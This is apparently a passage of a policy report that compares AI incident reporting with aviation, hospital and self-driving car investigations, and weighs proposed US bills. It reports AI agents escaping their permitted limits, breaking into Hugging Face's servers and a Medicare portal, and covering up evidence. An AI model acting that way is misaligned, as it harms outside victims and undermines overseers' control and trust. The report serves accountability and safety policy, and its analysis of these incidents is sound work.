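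The companies involved take part because they know the aircraft best. NTSB's *The Party System* sets out the terms. The NTSB can invite a manufacturer or airline to supply technical experts, who report to the NTSB during the inquiry. It does not accept lawyers. The companies check the factual reports for accuracy but have no role in the analysis or in writing the final report. They may submit their own view of the cause, which the NTSB places in a public file. OpenAI had much more influence over METR's study of the Hugging Face attack, since it could remove material. Under the NTSB's rules, it would have had to argue for its version in a public document.

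The rules also forbid companies from publishing their own theories during an investigation, as AI developers did in the summer of 2026. In January 2024, a panel called a door plug blew out of a Boeing 737 Max 9 in flight. That June, a Boeing executive gave reporters unpublished details and suggested possible causes. The NTSB announced that Boeing would lose access to the information the inquiry produced and could not question other participants at the hearing (*Boeing Sanctioned for Sharing Non-Public Investigative Information With Media*, 2024). In its letter to Boeing, the NTSB (2024) explained that until it adopts a final report, only its staff may release investigative information, and they may release only verified facts.

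A rule like this would have prevented OpenAI's overconfident account of its agents' motive and Anthropic's withdrawn explanation of its models' intrusions. But a year without explanation could do more harm in AI than in aviation, because developers release new models every few months. The NTSB reduces this problem by issuing urgent recommendations before it finishes an investigation. On January 29, 2025, an Army helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing 67 people. The NTSB published urgent recommendations 41 days later, and within three days the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, removed the dangerous stretch of helicopter route from its charts.

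The full explanation took a year. NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* includes the immediate cause, the helicopter crew's failure to stay clear of the jet, but begins with the FAA's decision to put a helicopter route so close to a runway approach and its failures to review its routes and data regularly and to act on earlier recommendations. These are management decisions, which OpenAI explained less than any other part of the Hugging Face case.

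This is possible because the NTSB controls both the evidence and the report. AI developers have no equivalent investigator, and creating one would take more than copying the NTSB's procedures. Wei and Heim note that companies are more willing to join NTSB inquiries because they get access to information about the accident. An AI developer already has the transcripts, the training records and the model on its own servers, so it would lose little if an investigator shut it out, as the NTSB did to Boeing.

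An AI investigator would therefore need the legal power to obtain this evidence and make the developer preserve it. Aviation law has a strong version of that power. Under *Title 49* of the U.S. Code, anyone who knowingly and without authority conceals or withholds part of a crashed aircraft can go to prison for up to 10 years. For AI, the equivalent of the wreckage would include a working copy of the model, which METR could not use because OpenAI had encrypted it.

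Even the NTSB struggles to be fully independent. InvestigateTV's *Fly By* questioned its reliance on outside help, noting that it has fewer than 100 investigators for more than 1,200 aviation events a year. RAND's *Safety in the Skies* recommended strengthening the party process and giving fuller statements of cause. An AI agency would probably depend on companies even more, because many of the people who know how to train the largest models work for the developers it would investigate. It would also have to choose which incidents to investigate. OpenAI alone has reported more than 80 losses of control to California, and METR's visits covered only part of one attack.

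### What a plaintiff can take from an accident report

The NTSB can write frankly about fault partly because the U.S. Code bars people from using any part of its accident reports in a civil action for damages over something the report mentions.

This protection covers only the Board's report, which contains the probable cause. eCFR's *§ 835.2 Definitions*, part of the NTSB's regulations, distinguishes that report from the investigators' factual reports, which plaintiffs may use. A widow suing an airline can therefore show the jury that a mechanic left out a bolt, but she needs her own expert to argue that the missing bolt caused the crash. This arrangement addresses the concern that a safe harbor for AI developers would keep injured people from recovering what they are owed. It also avoids a problem that arises after data breaches, when companies' lawyers try to keep both the facts and the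 analysis in forensic reports secret.

Copying the statute word for word would do little about the cases OpenAI now faces. The statute's ban covers civil actions *for damages*. Neither the nonprofit LASST nor California is seeking damages, so both could argue that the ban did not apply to them.

The NTSB statute also protects a government agency's report, whereas a developer would be writing about itself. Railroads offer a closer model. *Reports not evidence in civil actions for damages*, another section of federal law, keeps railroads' mandatory accident reports to the government out of damages suits. A similar rule for AI could cover compulsory root-cause disclosures. But a railroad's report mostly records an event that passengers, crew and local police also saw. After an AI incident, the developer's account may be the only detailed one, so excluding all of it could leave a victim without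 a case. A better rule would follow the NTSB's distinction and protect the developer's analysis, but not its timeline or logs.

### Reporting near misses to NASA

Most close calls in aviation never lead to an NTSB investigation. Since 1975, the FAA has invited pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others to report them to NASA, which has no power to punish anyone. NASA removes the names and publishes the lessons. It now generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month and has collected over 2.3 million, according to the program's newsletter, *CALLBACK*.

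People who report get confidentiality and a limited form of immunity. FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) explains that NASA stamps the part of the form that identifies the reporter and sends it back as a receipt, normally without keeping a copy. If the FAA finds out about the violation some other way, the reporter can produce the receipt. The FAA may still record a violation, but it will not impose a fine or suspend a license if all of these are true:

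- The violation was inadvertent.
- It involved no crime or accident, and did not reveal a lack of competence.
- The FAA has not found the person in violation in the previous five years.
- The person reported it within 10 days of when they knew, or *should have known*, about it.

Suppose a pilot strays into closed airspace on May 1, realizes it that day, and reports it on May 8. If the FAA discovers the violation from radar records in June, the pilot keeps their license. A pilot who waited until May 20 to report would not have that protection. The words "should have known" prevent people from gaining time by not looking. If the deadline in an AI law starts at discovery, developers can gain time that way.

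The immunity covers FAA penalties but not private lawsuits, and it mainly protects individuals. AI companies have people in a similar position, such as the OpenAI employees who saw agents using an unauthorized message board in May 2026. If they could have reported it to a neutral agency without risking their jobs, someone outside the company might have recognized the danger before July.

The condition that a violation be inadvertent would be harder to apply to an AI developer. Developers by definition don't intend behavioral incidents, so every incident could qualify as inadvertent. But OpenAI deliberately ran its agents without some of the usual safeguards, and a regulator might reasonably refuse immunity for harm that followed from that decision.

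Reports would also be difficult to keep anonymous. Thousands of pilots might have misread an altitude, but only a few companies train the most capable models. Many people in the industry would recognize the source of a report about hundreds of agents sharing a message board, even without a name on it.

Wei and Heim doubt that the aviation model would transfer easily. NASA also runs a near-miss program for railroads, but only 23 of about 800 US railroads joined, and some of those left because they thought it was ineffective. Wei and Heim point out that competition discourages AI developers from sharing, and that AI companies have almost no labor unions, which help run some of aviation's other reporting programs. The FAA also has a close relationship with the airlines, and a regulator equally close to AI developers might end up serving their interests.

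Collecting reports also achieves little if nobody acts on them. Homendy (2026), in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, told Congress that pilots had used a separate airline program to file 85 reports of close calls between helicopters and airplanes near the Washington airport in less than five years before the collision. Tracking data showed that aircraft there had come within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other an average of 390 times a month. An FAA system flagged 874 possible risks in the area over about three years, but the reviewers concentrated on whether anyone had broken a rule and classified none as near midair collisions. OpenAI's staff made a similar mistake when they traced an alert to a test and let the test continue.

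### Recommendations nobody has to follow

The NTSB can only recommend changes, so publishing a good explanation doesn't guarantee that anyone will fix the problem. Its record is still fairly good. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation Acceptance Rates by Year* shows an acceptance rate between 80 and 83 percent from 1988 to 2008. In 2025, according to *Safety Recommendations*, the agency closed 67 recommendations after acceptable action and nine after unacceptable action, so 88 percent of the outcomes were acceptable.

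One of the successes followed a 2022 seaplane crash in Washington State that killed all 10 people aboard. Investigators found that a missing lock ring had let part of the tail control system unscrew in flight. The manufacturer then told mechanics to replace the ring every time they disassembled the part, and rewrote its assembly instructions. Anyone who maintains the same type of plane can use that fix.

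The acceptance rates overstate how effective the system is, because they leave out recommendations still open, and closing one usually takes several years. InvestigateTV's *Up in the Air* examined 25 years of recommendations to the FAA. Nearly a quarter had ended in unacceptable action or needed replacing after a later crash. The NTSB considered the FAA's response unacceptable for about a third of the 187 still open.

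The Washington collision fits this pattern. Shepardson (2026) reports in *US NTSB says one-third of FAA answers to safety recommendations are ‘unacceptable’* that the NTSB rejected the FAA's response to 11 of its 33 recommendations. One of these, which the NTSB had made before, was to require a system that would have warned the jet's crew 59 seconds before impact. In July 2026, six months after the NTSB adopted its report, its chair complained in *Statement from NTSB Chairwoman Jennifer Homendy on the open recommendations* that the country was "no closer" to addressing many of the serious safety gaps.

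None of these figures measures how many lives the recommendations saved. Flying also became safer because of better engines, training and warning systems, and there is no similar country or period without investigations to compare against. The figures suggest that even excellent explanations of AI incidents would leave a substantial minority of problems unfixed unless a regulator could order the fixes. The FAA can order airlines to fix problems, but no US agency has similar authority over how developers train and test AI models.

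### Hospitals that explain their errors

Hospitals, like AI developers, usually investigate their own mistakes, and they also fear that honesty will lead to lawsuits. Some hospitals have tried programs for explaining errors to patients anyway. They investigate an injury, tell the patient what happened, and, if the care was at fault, apologize and offer money before the patient sues. If they conclude that the care was appropriate, they explain why and defend themselves in court if necessary.

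The best-known study, *Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error Disclosure Program* (2010), by Allen Kachalia and colleagues, compared claims at the University of Michigan Health System before and after it introduced a disclosure program, using records from 1995 to 2007. The hospital system began the program in 2001 and had fully introduced it by 2003.

| University of Michigan | Before | After | Change |
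|---|---|---|---|
| New claims per month, per 100,000 patient encounters | 7.03 | 4.52 | −36% |
| Lawsuits per month, per 100,000 patient encounters | 2.13 | 0.75 | −65% |
| Median time to resolve a claim | 1.36 years | 0.95 years | −30% |

Total liability costs, again adjusted for the number of patients, fell by about 59 percent. Legal expenses and payments to patients each fell by a similar proportion.

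These numbers are impressive, but the study had no comparison group, and malpractice claims were falling across Michigan in the later part of the period. The university also employs its doctors and insures itself, so one organization could admit an error and pay for it. At many other hospitals, the doctor, the hospital and their insurers are separate and may want to blame one another. The study measured claims and costs rather than injuries, so it can't show that patients became safer.

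Later evidence is weaker but still reassuring. *Effects of a Communication-and-Resolution Program on Hospitals' Malpractice Claims and Costs* (Kachalia et al., 2018) compared four Massachusetts hospitals that adopted such a program with similar hospitals that did not. It found better trends in new claims and legal defense costs at some of the four, and no significant change in the other outcomes. Liability trends did not worsen at any of the four. With so few hospitals, the study could have missed a moderate effect in either direction, but it gives little support to the fear that explaining errors leads to ruinous litigation.

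Michelle Mello and colleagues' 2017 study of a program at Massachusetts hospitals helps explain why the cost stayed low. In 91 percent of cases, the hospital found that the patient did not qualify for compensation. The median payment was $75,000, and only 5 percent of cases led to a claim or lawsuit. Most of the program's work was therefore investigating and explaining what had happened.

The offer of money still seems to matter. Most US states have "apology laws," which prevent patients from using a doctor's apology as evidence. In *"Sorry" Is Never Enough* (2019), Benjamin McMichael, Larry Van Horn and Kip Viscusi studied these laws using a national insurer's claims records. The laws made no substantial difference for surgeons and increased the chance of a lawsuit for doctors who did not regularly operate. Apologies may alert patients to errors they had not noticed, while the laws provide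 no compensation. In a survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72 percent of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if their reports were protected from legal discovery. Legal protection may thus encourage people to disclose errors without making the people they tell less likely to sue.

AI developers could copy the hospital programs without a new law. Like the University of Michigan, a large developer can investigate, apologize and pay without another organization's agreement. Hugging Face and Services Australia were identifiable victims, so OpenAI could have offered to cover their cleanup costs along with its explanation. This would not have stopped the state attorneys general, who have their own reasons to sue. This approach also wouldn't work when nobody can identify the victims, as with GPT-4o's flattery.

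The hospital programs are weaker evidence for requiring *public* explanations. Hospitals tell patients what caused their injury, often in a private meeting, and other hospitals may learn nothing from it. The results show that hospitals can afford to tell victims the truth when they also offer compensation, but not what happens when rivals, journalists and prosecutors hear the explanation too.

### What Cruise left out

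In June 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car safety regulator, ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems. Originally, they had one day to report the most serious crashes and had to send an update on the tenth day. The reports cover what happened and how badly people were hurt, and include a written description that a company can ask NHTSA to keep out of the public database as confidential business information. The order does not require companies to identify a crash's root cause or report the total distance their cars have driven. Without that distance, readers can't tell whether a company with many crashes has less safe cars or just more of them on the road.

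On the night of October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over while she was trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet.

Cruise met with regulators the next day. According to a report by Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before those meetings. Staff planned to play the full video instead of describing the dragging, but poor internet connections disrupted the video in some meetings, and nobody mentioned the dragging aloud. Cruise's first written crash report to NHTSA also omitted the dragging.

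The dragging was the most important fact for anyone trying to prevent a repeat. The human driver started the accident, and Cruise could argue that its car had little time to avoid the first impact, but the dragging was a software failure. The car misjudged the collision as a side impact and did not recognize that someone was underneath it, so it followed its usual routine of moving out of traffic. Cruise later recalled 950 cars to change that behavior.

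California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it learned about the dragging from another government agency. It then asked Cruise for the rest of the video and received it on October 13. Cruise disputed this, insisting that it had shown officials the full video at the first meeting. Several authorities took action:

| Date | Authority | Consequence for Cruise |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | California Department of Motor Vehicles | Suspended its driverless permits |
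| June 2024 | California Public Utilities Commission | $112,500 penalty |
| September 2024 | NHTSA | $1.5 million penalty and extra reporting duties |
| November 2024 | US Justice Department | $500,000 fine, and an admission that it had filed a false report to influence a federal investigation |

The fines came to about $2.1 million, a trivial sum for a company on which General Motors had spent billions. Losing the permits did Cruise much more harm. It stopped its driverless service across the country within days, and its chief executive resigned the following month. General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi business in December 2024, citing the cost and growing competition, so the collision was probably not the only reason.

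Cruise's own investigators and the government described the omission differently. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which investigated for Cruise, criticized the company's leadership and its "us versus them" attitude toward regulators, but did not find that employees had set out to deceive them. Ten months later, Cruise admitted to the Justice Department that it had filed a false report. The two conclusions concern different questions and don't necessarily contradict each other, but a company's own lawyers have reason to choose the gentler interpretation of unclear evidence.

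Cruise was able to leave the dragging out of the report that the order required. The omission came to light because there was a video and the agencies asking questions talked to each other. AI incidents sometimes leave evidence with outsiders too, such as the OpenAI server name that Hugging Face found in its records. But when an agent misbehaves inside a developer's network, the developer may have the only copy of the evidence. A regulator could make omissions riskier by requiring developers to submit the relevant transcripts with their account.

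Some of the penalties for lying also apply to AI developers. Knowingly making a materially false statement to a US federal agency is already a crime, so a developer that reports an incident to the White House's task force has a reason not to invent facts. However, US developers need no permit to run a model, so a state has no permit to suspend, as California suspended Cruise's. The European Commission has a power closer to California's, since it can require a provider to restrict or withdraw a model.

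A law that penalizes omissions also has to define clearly what companies must include. Wei and Heim describe how carmakers exploited vague NHTSA rules about which defect documents to hand over. Some gave confusing answers or denied that a problem affected safety, and one manufacturer later recalled cars for the defects NHTSA had identified. A duty to report "relevant information" about an AI incident would invite similar arguments. The law could instead require companies to list everything the system did from its first unintended action until someone stopped it. That requirement would clearly have covered the dragging, and it would also cover an agent that kept attacking after its first break-in.

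NHTSA relaxed its crash-reporting order in June 2025. Companies got five days instead of one to report serious crashes and no longer had to report minor ones with less than $1,000 of property damage. The longer deadline gives companies more time to check their facts, but it would not have made Cruise's report accurate, since more than 100 employees knew about the dragging on the first day.

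## Proposed rules for AI incidents, tested on real cases

Researchers and members of Congress have proposed rules that would make AI developers report more than current law requires. Most of the proposals would send a developer's explanation to a government office, and few would guarantee that the public could read it.

### The proposals and their status

GovAI made seven recommendations in September 2026. It wants governments to extend compulsory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, testing and internal use. It also wants them to require independent investigations of sufficiently serious cases, specify which data developers must keep, and make it easier to trace an agent to the company running it. The other two recommendations are to try out safe harbors and to require developers to plan their fixes, with checks that they carry out the fixes and that the lessons reach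 the rest of the industry.

In July, Arnold and Llerena of the Institute for Law and AI proposed a lower threshold for reporting, investigative powers for regulators, and clear confidentiality rules. METR published a plan for independent investigations on July 28 (METR, *Updates*). It had already documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions (The Decoder, *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*). METR wants developers to log such incidents systematically, and it wants outside researchers to lead or closely review the investigations of the worst ones.

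Wei and Heim offer a framework for designing a reporting system rather than proposing a single rule. It has seven parts: the system's goal, who reports to whom, what type of incident they report, how close it came to causing harm, whether reporting is compulsory, who knows the reporter's identity, and what happens afterward. They suggest that a country that wants both learning and accountability may need a separate system for each.

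Two bills in the US House of Representatives deal directly with incident reports. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) in June, before the Hugging Face attack. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) two days after OpenAI's admission. The dates in the table come from LegiScan's tracking pages, *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) and *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

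| Proposal | Latest recorded step | What the public would get |
|---|---|---|
| GovAI | Recommendations, September 2026 | Lessons shared across the industry |
| Arnold and Llerena | Recommendations, July 2026 | Whatever officials consider appropriate to release |
| METR | Proposal, July 2026 | Basic facts early, then the findings of a longer investigation |
| AI Incident Reporting Act (H.R. 9477) | House committee, June 25, 2026 | Nothing from the reports |
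| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | House committees, July 23, 2026 | Redacted audits; anonymized incident totals go to Congress and the president |

*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that committees had approved 11 AI bills by September 17, but none had reached the House floor. A week later, *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (Gold, 2026) described a Senate measure with disclosure requirements that the FTC would enforce. Fischer and Presta found that, as of November 30, no federal law clearly required developers to report agents that break out of their limits.

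In Australia, the Medicare breach has increased interest in new rules. Tsipursky, in *AI near misses*, argues that the country's new AI framework should include a register of near misses. The government could start with its own agencies and high-impact systems, test a common reporting form, and expand the register later. This is an outside proposal, not government policy. A register that relied on agencies to report would not have recorded the Medicare breach, because Services Australia didn't notice it.

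### What should trigger a report

State laws mostly require reports only after serious harm. Arnold and Llerena would make developers report whatever is most likely to change the government's or the public's understanding of the risks, such as unexpected behavior, signs of advanced hacking ability, or failures of safety measures. These reports would provide warnings before anyone gets hurt. But developers can't easily predict what would surprise officials, so Arnold and Llerena want regulators to have the power to define and update the details.

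Moran's bill lists behaviors instead. A developer would have to report a model that tries to evade human oversight, deceive its operators, get around safeguards or gain unauthorized access to systems. The list is easier to apply but very broad. If a developer ran 10 million agent tasks a day and one in 100,000 involved such an attempt, it would have to report 100 events a day.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, warned in Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025) that sweeping disclosure rules can burden developers without producing useful information. He would focus on critical incidents involving specific capabilities. Rules could also let developers report minor attempts as quarterly totals and require a separate report only when an agent leaves its permitted environment or enters someone else's system.

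The bill also covers some near misses, but only those in which luck, rather than the developer's safeguards, prevented a serious risk. If a developer leaves a copy of a model's weights on an open server and nobody happens to download them, the developer may have to report the mistake. If its own security scan finds the mistake first, this clause does not apply. This exclusion limits paperwork and rewards good safeguards, but officials would learn less about how often those safeguards are the only thing preventing an accident. The federal guidance is broader and, as Hoefer explains, counts any event that created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of an incident.

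A low reporting threshold could discourage developers from running the risky tests they use to find many dangers. Moran's bill partly addresses this by exempting behavior that appears only because a test was designed to bring it out, if the model is not in public use and the behavior doesn't indicate how the model would act in public use. The exemption probably would not cover the Hugging Face attack, because ExploitGym was designed to bring out hacking only against the test's own targets, and one of the two models was already public. Developers could still run dangerous tests without filing reports as long as the agents stayed inside the test environment.

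Smaller developers would find a full investigation harder to afford. The FRONTIER Act addresses this by giving larger companies more duties. Any company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations would have to report critical incidents. Yearly audits would apply only to those that, over three years, had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI. Continuous outside assessment would apply only to those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period. A $500,000 investigation would cost 1 percent of three-year revenue for a company at the $50 million threshold and 0.01 percent for one at the $5 billion threshold.

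Small companies should still have to notify victims, since a short notice takes little work and a small company's agent can do as much damage as a large one's.

Rules can also let people outside the developer report incidents. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on its servers before OpenAI knew its agents were responsible. Wei and Heim cite a study which estimated that the FAA received reports of 91 percent of collisions between aircraft and wildlife. Most of those reports came through one central system, but at least 10 other systems contributed. The FRONTIER Act would let members of the public submit incident reports, although it would require officials to review only those from developers.

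### When the clock should start

The FRONTIER Act would give a developer 72 hours from when it learns enough to reasonably believe that a critical incident has happened. Moran's bill would give it seven days from when it knows or reasonably believes that a listed event has happened. Both deadlines can start before the developer is certain. Adding "or should have known," as in NASA's program for pilots, would cover developers that never examine their records, but it would also let officials judge in hindsight which of thousands of alerts an engineer should have taken seriously.

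Arnold and Llerena suggest that deadlines may be looser for many incidents, including ones like the Hugging Face attack. If a quick report would interfere with the response, the developer could send a simple notice first and a thorough report after resolving the incident. This delay works for explanations but not for warnings to victims, who may need to close a security hole or change passwords immediately.

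Developers might also explain an incident prematurely. According to The Decoder, METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests narrower early inquiries to establish basic facts. Moran's bill would require a developer to include only what it knows when it files, then send supplements. Neither approach would stop a company from volunteering a guess to journalists, as OpenAI did about its agents' motive. A rule could forbid that, as the NTSB does, but in the US a ban would raise free-speech problems.

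### What to report, and who investigates

The FRONTIER Act would require little more in an incident report than California does, although officials could add requirements later. Moran's bill would require developers to report any known "safeguard failure, or other relevant causal or contextual information." This comes closer to requiring a root cause, but developers would not have to run experiments to find one.

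Companies can satisfy a fixed form by ticking boxes. Open-ended questions allow vaguer answers, but they can be much harder to answer without a real investigation. METR's questions, as listed by The Decoder, include whether the agent would have done something worse in other circumstances, whether particular training runs reinforced the behavior, and whether the planned fixes would reliably address the causes. A form could still cover the timeline and which safeguards were active, since officials need those facts in the same format from every company.

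Arnold and Llerena point out that authorities often won't know what to ask until after a serious event, so they recommend investigative powers. Moran's bill would let the Commerce Department issue subpoenas to check whether a developer had complied with the reporting law, but it would not give the department a general power to investigate why a model misbehaved.

METR wants outside researchers to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. Ideally, they could also remove parts of the training data and see whether the behavior changes. Developers could refuse most of this if the arrangement stayed voluntary. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, said the public would be furious if an aircraft manufacturer limited a crash investigation as OpenAI limited METR's (Fortune, 2026). Fortune argued for a regulator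 that could compel companies to cooperate.

The main difficulty is finding enough investigators. If a full inquiry took five people two months, investigating all 44 of METR's incidents would take about 37 person-years. Independent investigations therefore have to be limited to the most serious cases, as METR and GovAI propose.

The FRONTIER Act could help create a supply of investigators. It would license outside organizations to assess the largest developers' safety measures, set rules on conflicts of interest, and require the assessors to disclose any material limits on their access. But the developer would choose and hire the assessor, so the assessor would have a reason to please its client. After an incident, a regulator could instead assign the investigator and bill the developer.

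### Keeping the evidence

An investigator with a subpoena can't recover records that no longer exist. GovAI wants the law to specify what developers must preserve. For a serious incident, that should include a working copy of the model as well as the records.

However, transcripts can contain customers' private data, and thieves could steal a stored copy of a dangerous model. To reduce these risks, a developer could delete routine customer records on a schedule, stopping when an incident occurs, and keep the model encrypted, provided that authorized investigators can run it in a secure setting.

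Agents may tamper with the records too. In October, according to its *Updates*, METR recommended treating the tools that record agents' behavior as security-critical infrastructure because AI systems are starting to cover up evidence. A preservation rule therefore has to protect logs from agents as well as from careless deletion.

### Publishing, redacting and keeping secrets

Confidential reports let a developer describe weaknesses and training methods that it would not publish. Arnold and Llerena want assurances of confidentiality, but they also value public discussion because academics, skeptics and employees of rival companies raised useful questions after OpenAI's first announcement.

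Secrecy can also hide how common a problem is. *Anthropic isn't talking in that much detail in public*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the public knows about OpenAI's internal failures only because its agents hacked an outside company. McGregor told Bloomberg Government that without good government statistics, people will blame even the most responsible company for the harm the least responsible one causes.

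Anonymized statistics would help with this, but they would explain as little as California's yearly summary. Under the FRONTIER Act, officials would send Congress and the president aggregated information once a year, starting by January 2028. An incident in early spring could therefore be left out of the totals for most of a year.

The same bill has a better method for redactions. A developer could remove trade secrets and security details from a published audit, but would have to describe the kind of information removed, justify the removal, keep the original for five years and give officials an unredacted copy. If the same rules applied to incident reports, a regulator could check whether a company had claimed trade secrecy to hide an embarrassing decision.

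Some details need to stay private until a company fixes the flaw, but secrecy doesn't hide a flaw from attackers who have already found it. Ben Colman, who runs the deepfake detection company Reality Defender, told Bloomberg Government that when organizations hide security problems, only hackers and other bad actors know about them. A regulator could approve a delay with an expiration date, so that the company can't withhold the details indefinitely.

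### Immunity and penalties

Of these proposals, Moran's bill would give developers the strongest legal protection. Nobody could use a report as evidence against the developer that filed it or demand it in discovery, and the same would apply to material the developer created solely to prepare the report. Governments could not use the information to regulate the developer or take enforcement action against it, except to enforce the reporting law itself or to address a risk to national security or public safety.

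The developer could still be liable for the incident if a victim proved the case using information obtained independently. This gives companies a good reason to be candid with the government. But if the report is the only detailed account, victims may have no other evidence to use.

The protection would also cover only the report and its preparation. Like the relief White House officials urged in November, it would do little to protect a company that published the same analysis on its website.

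Caroline Jeanmarie of the Future Society, a nonprofit that wants a national incident database, argued in Bloomberg Government that well-designed reporting reduces the risk of lawsuits because a company that shares incidents and makes improvements has evidence that it acted reasonably. This is plausible for careful companies, though a report could also prove that a company ignored a warning. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes a House Democrat's draft that would take the opposite approach from Moran's and make it easier for injured people to sue developers.

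Penalties create a similar conflict. Timothy Laseter, who teaches operations strategy at the University of Virginia, warned that companies might hide problems if reporting them automatically led to punishment or shutdowns (Buie-Moltz, *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance*). His colleague Chris Parker compared AI incidents to product recalls, in which companies need both incentives to disclose defects and credible consequences for failing to act. The law could therefore punish concealment more severely than a reported failure.

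Moran's bill would allow penalties of up to $2 million for each day of a continuing violation. A developer that knowingly left a required cause out of its report for 30 days could owe up to $60 million. That penalty is large enough to matter, but it should not apply to honest mistakes that a company corrects.

The FRONTIER Act would impose fines of up to $1 million a day for violations, but its specific ban on false statements covers the reports developers publish when releasing models, not their incident reports. The general federal law against lying to the government would still apply to an incident report, but not to a misleading blog post.

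### Checking the fixes

The main weakness of NTSB recommendations is that nobody has to follow them. The repair plans and follow-up that GovAI recommends would address this, but a developer might feel bound to finish a repair that later evidence shows to be useless. The developer should be able to change the plan, as long as it explains why and tests the replacement.

The AI Kill Switch Act, which Moran introduced with the California Democrat Ted Lieu, is more drastic. It would let the Homeland Security Department order emergency action against systems that could cause catastrophic harm, and would require developers to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their models, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). A shutdown can stop an attack, but developers can't learn from it what to change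 before restarting, as OpenAI's restart of its tests in early July showed.

### Can the US government compel an explanation?

The First Amendment limits the US government's power to make companies speak. Courts are most lenient when the government requires them to disclose plain facts. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), an Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no fees, without mentioning that they might owe court costs. The Supreme Court allowed Ohio to require that such ads mention those costs. It held that a state can require "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about the terms of a service, if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and not unjustified or unduly burdensome.

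In 2014, the federal appeals court in Washington extended this reasoning to disclosures required for reasons other than preventing deception. In *American Meat Institute v. USDA*, it upheld a rule requiring meat labels to show where the animals were born, raised and slaughtered.

Courts have been stricter when a required statement involves controversy or opinion. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled against a California law that made licensed pregnancy clinics tell patients about state-funded services, including abortion. In *National Association of Manufacturers v. SEC* (2015), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., struck down a requirement that companies disclose when their products had not been found free of minerals that finance armed groups in and around the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

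In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the federal appeals court that covers California found that the state probably could not make social media companies report how they define and moderate categories such as hate speech. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), it reached a similar conclusion about a law that made online businesses assess how their products might expose children to harmful material.

A rule requiring developers to state that agents entered 41 servers between two dates would be fairly easy to defend, because anyone with the logs can check the statement. But an incident report isn't an advertisement, so a developer could argue that *Zauderer*'s lenient test doesn't apply. A requirement to name the cause is harder to defend when experts disagree about it, and a requirement to say whether the incident increases catastrophic risk looks a lot like the assessments in *NetChoice*.

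Legislators could reduce the problem by requiring developers to supply evidence, test results and a list of what they don't know, and having an official investigator publish the conclusion. *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988) gives this approach some support. The Supreme Court struck down a rule that made professional fundraisers tell potential donors how much of their collections had gone to charity, but noted that the state could itself publish the financial forms fundraisers filed.

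Sending a report through an official doesn't remove every legal problem, since the state would also have published the reports that companies in *X Corp.* had to file. The content still has to be mainly factual. xAI's appeal over California's training-data law may show how courts will apply these cases to AI developers.

### Three rules and two incidents

Applying different rules to the Hugging Face and Medicare cases gives a rough idea of what each rule would have changed. Voluntary practice is what actually happened. The confidential rule follows Moran's bill, which would require a report to the Commerce Department within seven days. The comparison assumes that the bill was in force and covered the models involved.

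The staged public rule is hypothetical, and its deadlines are illustrative. They would all run from when someone at the developer learns that an agent has left its permitted limits. The developer would have three days to tell the regulator and any affected organization, and seven days to tell the public, though the regulator could delay the public notice while a security hole remained open. A first public report on causes would be due after 45 days, and a version reviewed by independent investigators would be due after 120 days.

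| What people would learn | Voluntary practice | Confidential report | Staged public report |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face | July 21 | No public date guaranteed (inferred) | By July 26 (inferred) |
| Agents had escaped in May | August 5 | No public date guaranteed (inferred) | About June 2, or September 2 if the clock started in July (inferred) |
| Why staff dismissed the warnings | Not in the August reports | No public date guaranteed (inferred) | November 16 at the latest, if the clock started in July (inferred) |
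| Outside review of the causes and fixes | August 26, limited mostly to the agents' behavior | No public date guaranteed (inferred) | November 16, if the clock started in July (inferred) |
| Services Australia learns of the Medicare breach | September 10 | No date guaranteed (inferred) | August 15 (inferred) |
| The public learns of the Medicare breach | By September 24 | No public date guaranteed (inferred) | August 19, or after a fix (inferred) |
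| Why the agent broke into the portal | Mainly events, from September 28 | No public date guaranteed (inferred) | First report September 26; reviewed version December 10 (inferred) |

If the deadlines had run from the July 19 alert, the staged rule would not have sped up OpenAI's first announcement or its technical report, because OpenAI published both before they were due. The rule would have improved what the public learned, because independent investigators could have examined the training runs, the staff's decisions and the repairs, all of which OpenAI kept outside METR's study. They might still have failed to find a definite cause in 120 days.

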